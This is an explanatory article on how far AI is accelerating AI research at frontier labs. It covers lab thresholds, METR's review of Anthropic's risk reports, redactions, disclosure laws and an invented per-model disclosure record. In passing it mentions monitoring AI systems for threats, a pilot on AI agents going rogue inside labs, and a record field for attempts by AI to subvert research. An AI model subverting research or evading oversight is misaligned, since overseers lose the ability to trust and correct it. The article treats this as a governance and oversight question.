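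OpenAI and Google DeepMind defined their thresholds differently in the frameworks that Chan and colleagues cited in March. A model reached OpenAI's "High" level if it helped the company's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as an excellent mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. Google DeepMind recommended high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

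OpenAI's definition therefore depends on uplift, and Google DeepMind's on what a model could do. A laboratory whose researchers all get twice as much done, but whose models improve only 1.3 times as fast, could be past OpenAI's threshold and well short of Anthropic's. OpenAI may be close to its own threshold. Its researchers' survey answers implied that each researcher using agents does the work of about 1.7 people, and an assistant is presumably worth somewhat less than a second researcher.

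### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less sure than before, because models had reached the maximum scores on its best task-based tests. The February report had the same problem, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

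METR examined the August report with access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The private figures implied an acceleration very close to 2. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

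METR could reach both conclusions because the threshold is an early warning. A laboratory that crosses it needs to prepare for faster progress, even if its current models couldn't do much harm.

In August Anthropic had said that it didn't believe its models had reached the line, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts. Its position then changed quickly, mostly in documents for investors before it sold shares to the public. Zinner traces the changes:

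- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

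The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) had already concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic was past the threshold. She works at METR but was not involved in the project.

It makes sense for a laboratory to act on a forecast, because if it waits for benchmark trends, research will already have sped up. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and did not specify in its filing which models it expects to speed up research, by how much, or when.

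Reaching the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from both staff and AI systems, and do more ambitious security research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to those on its own.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's recent training runs have finished a month or two apart, so a 14-day wait would fill a fair part of that gap. With a 90-day wait, one or two newer models could finish training before Anthropic could use the first to improve others. Nobody can enforce such a rule without knowing which model did which work and when. The 14 days start when training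 ends, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), so the rule may not cover early copies that staff use while a model is still training.

### What outsiders can check

Most of the publicly available figures are ones that laboratories chose to publish. Outside evaluators see more, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that their access is at the companies' discretion.

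The terms of METR's work at Anthropic allowed the company to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgment about the missing material.

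Redaction was less of a problem in a pilot earlier in 2026, which covered the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The difference may be because the reasons for a laboratory's speed are more valuable to competitors than evidence about rogue agents.

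Embedded evaluators should be able to see records as staff create them, rather than a selection the company prepares for a visit. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic says it is giving six people from METR much the same access to its offices and researchers as employees have. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations, but some critics doubt that it can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Mother Jones contrasts the arrangement with the much stricter independence standards for bank examiners.

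The law requires little disclosure of how much of the work AI does. Chan and colleagues cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company could presumably comply without publishing any measure of AI's share of the work. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which helps check one of the innocent explanations but doesn't reveal AI's share either.

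*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law on frontier AI. According to InfoCom, it would require companies to assess the risks of training and using models internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The law would also provide for embedded evaluators and allow a model's training or use to be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety. Amodei argues that voluntary promises aren't enough, because a single company that breaks them could endanger the public.

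### Secrecy and incentives

In a statement that ETV Bharat published, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and because revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

His argument is strong for methods, because a competitor that learned which use of agents had saved Anthropic the most time could copy it. It is much weaker for totals, because knowing that Claude leads 26% of the work hardly helps anyone else reach 27%. Chan and colleagues similarly rate the sensitivity of staff surveys as low, the capital share as moderate, and a full breakdown of compute as high.

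One proposal is for companies to report the more sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals protect secrets but can hide the most important change. If one of four equally fast laboratories doubles its pace while the others stay the same, the average rises by only 25%.

Laboratories have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much of their work AI does. A high AI share can impress investors, customers and recruits, so a company has little reason to correct an inflated figure. But Chan and colleagues note that companies may understate automation for fear of government intervention, and a company may also want to avoid the extra work required after crossing its own threshold. METR thought that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration. A company writing for investors has both incentives, because it wants to attract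 buyers but could be sued for hiding a known risk.

Companies also write the thresholds meant to constrain them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects laboratories to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Publishing the measurements would reduce this problem, because outsiders could apply the old definition as well as the new one.

### A record for each model

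A laboratory could publish a short record with every new model, including models it uses only internally. The record below, for an invented laboratory, gives compute as a ratio to the previous model's, so competitors learn less than they would from the actual amount.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model 7, which replaces Model 6 |
| Dates | Training ended 3 March; most staff got access 17 March; public release 2 June |
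| Models that helped, by agent hours | Model 6, 70%; Model 5, 20%; early copies of Model 7, 10% |
| Capabilities index | Up 6 points in 4 months (Model 6: up 5 in 4 months) |
| Human hours | 240,000, or 40,000 per point (Model 6: 50,000 per point) |
| Agent hours | 1.9 million |
| Training compute | 1.3 times Model 6's (Model 6: 1.3 times Model 5's) |
| Experiment compute | 1.5 times Model 6's (Model 6: 1.2 times Model 5's) |
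| Automation levels, fixed 2026 task list, by hours people would need | AL2 or below, 8%; AL3, 52%; AL4, 38%; AL5, 2% |
| Automation levels, current task list, same weights | AL2 or below, 15%; AL3, 55%; AL4, 29%; AL5, 1% |
| Researchers' time | Research, 45%; directing and reviewing AI, 35%; other, 20% |
| Capital share of research spending | 78% |
| AI's share of compute savings, by origin of the idea | 22% |
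| Defects that staff found after review | 3% of a random sample of agents' work |
| Outside check | Evaluators rated 200 tasks again and agreed with 83% of the levels |
| For evaluators only | Full breakdown of compute, AI's part in major decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research |

Most of this information would come from records that laboratories already keep or could easily start keeping. The hardest fields to fill in are probably the origin of each idea and the human hours, which need a rule for counting work that contributes to more than one model.

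In this entry, the index rose 18 points a year, compared with 15 for Model 6, an acceleration by a factor of 1.2. Human hours per point fell by a fifth, which looks like the effect of automation, but compute for experiments also grew faster than before, which could explain part of both changes.

AI leads more of the work on the fixed list than on the current one, which suggests that researchers have taken on new tasks that agents can't yet lead. AI led or fully handled 40% of the original work, but its ideas produced only 22% of the compute savings, so most of the valuable ideas still came from people. A reader who saw only one of these figures could easily be misled about who built Model 7.
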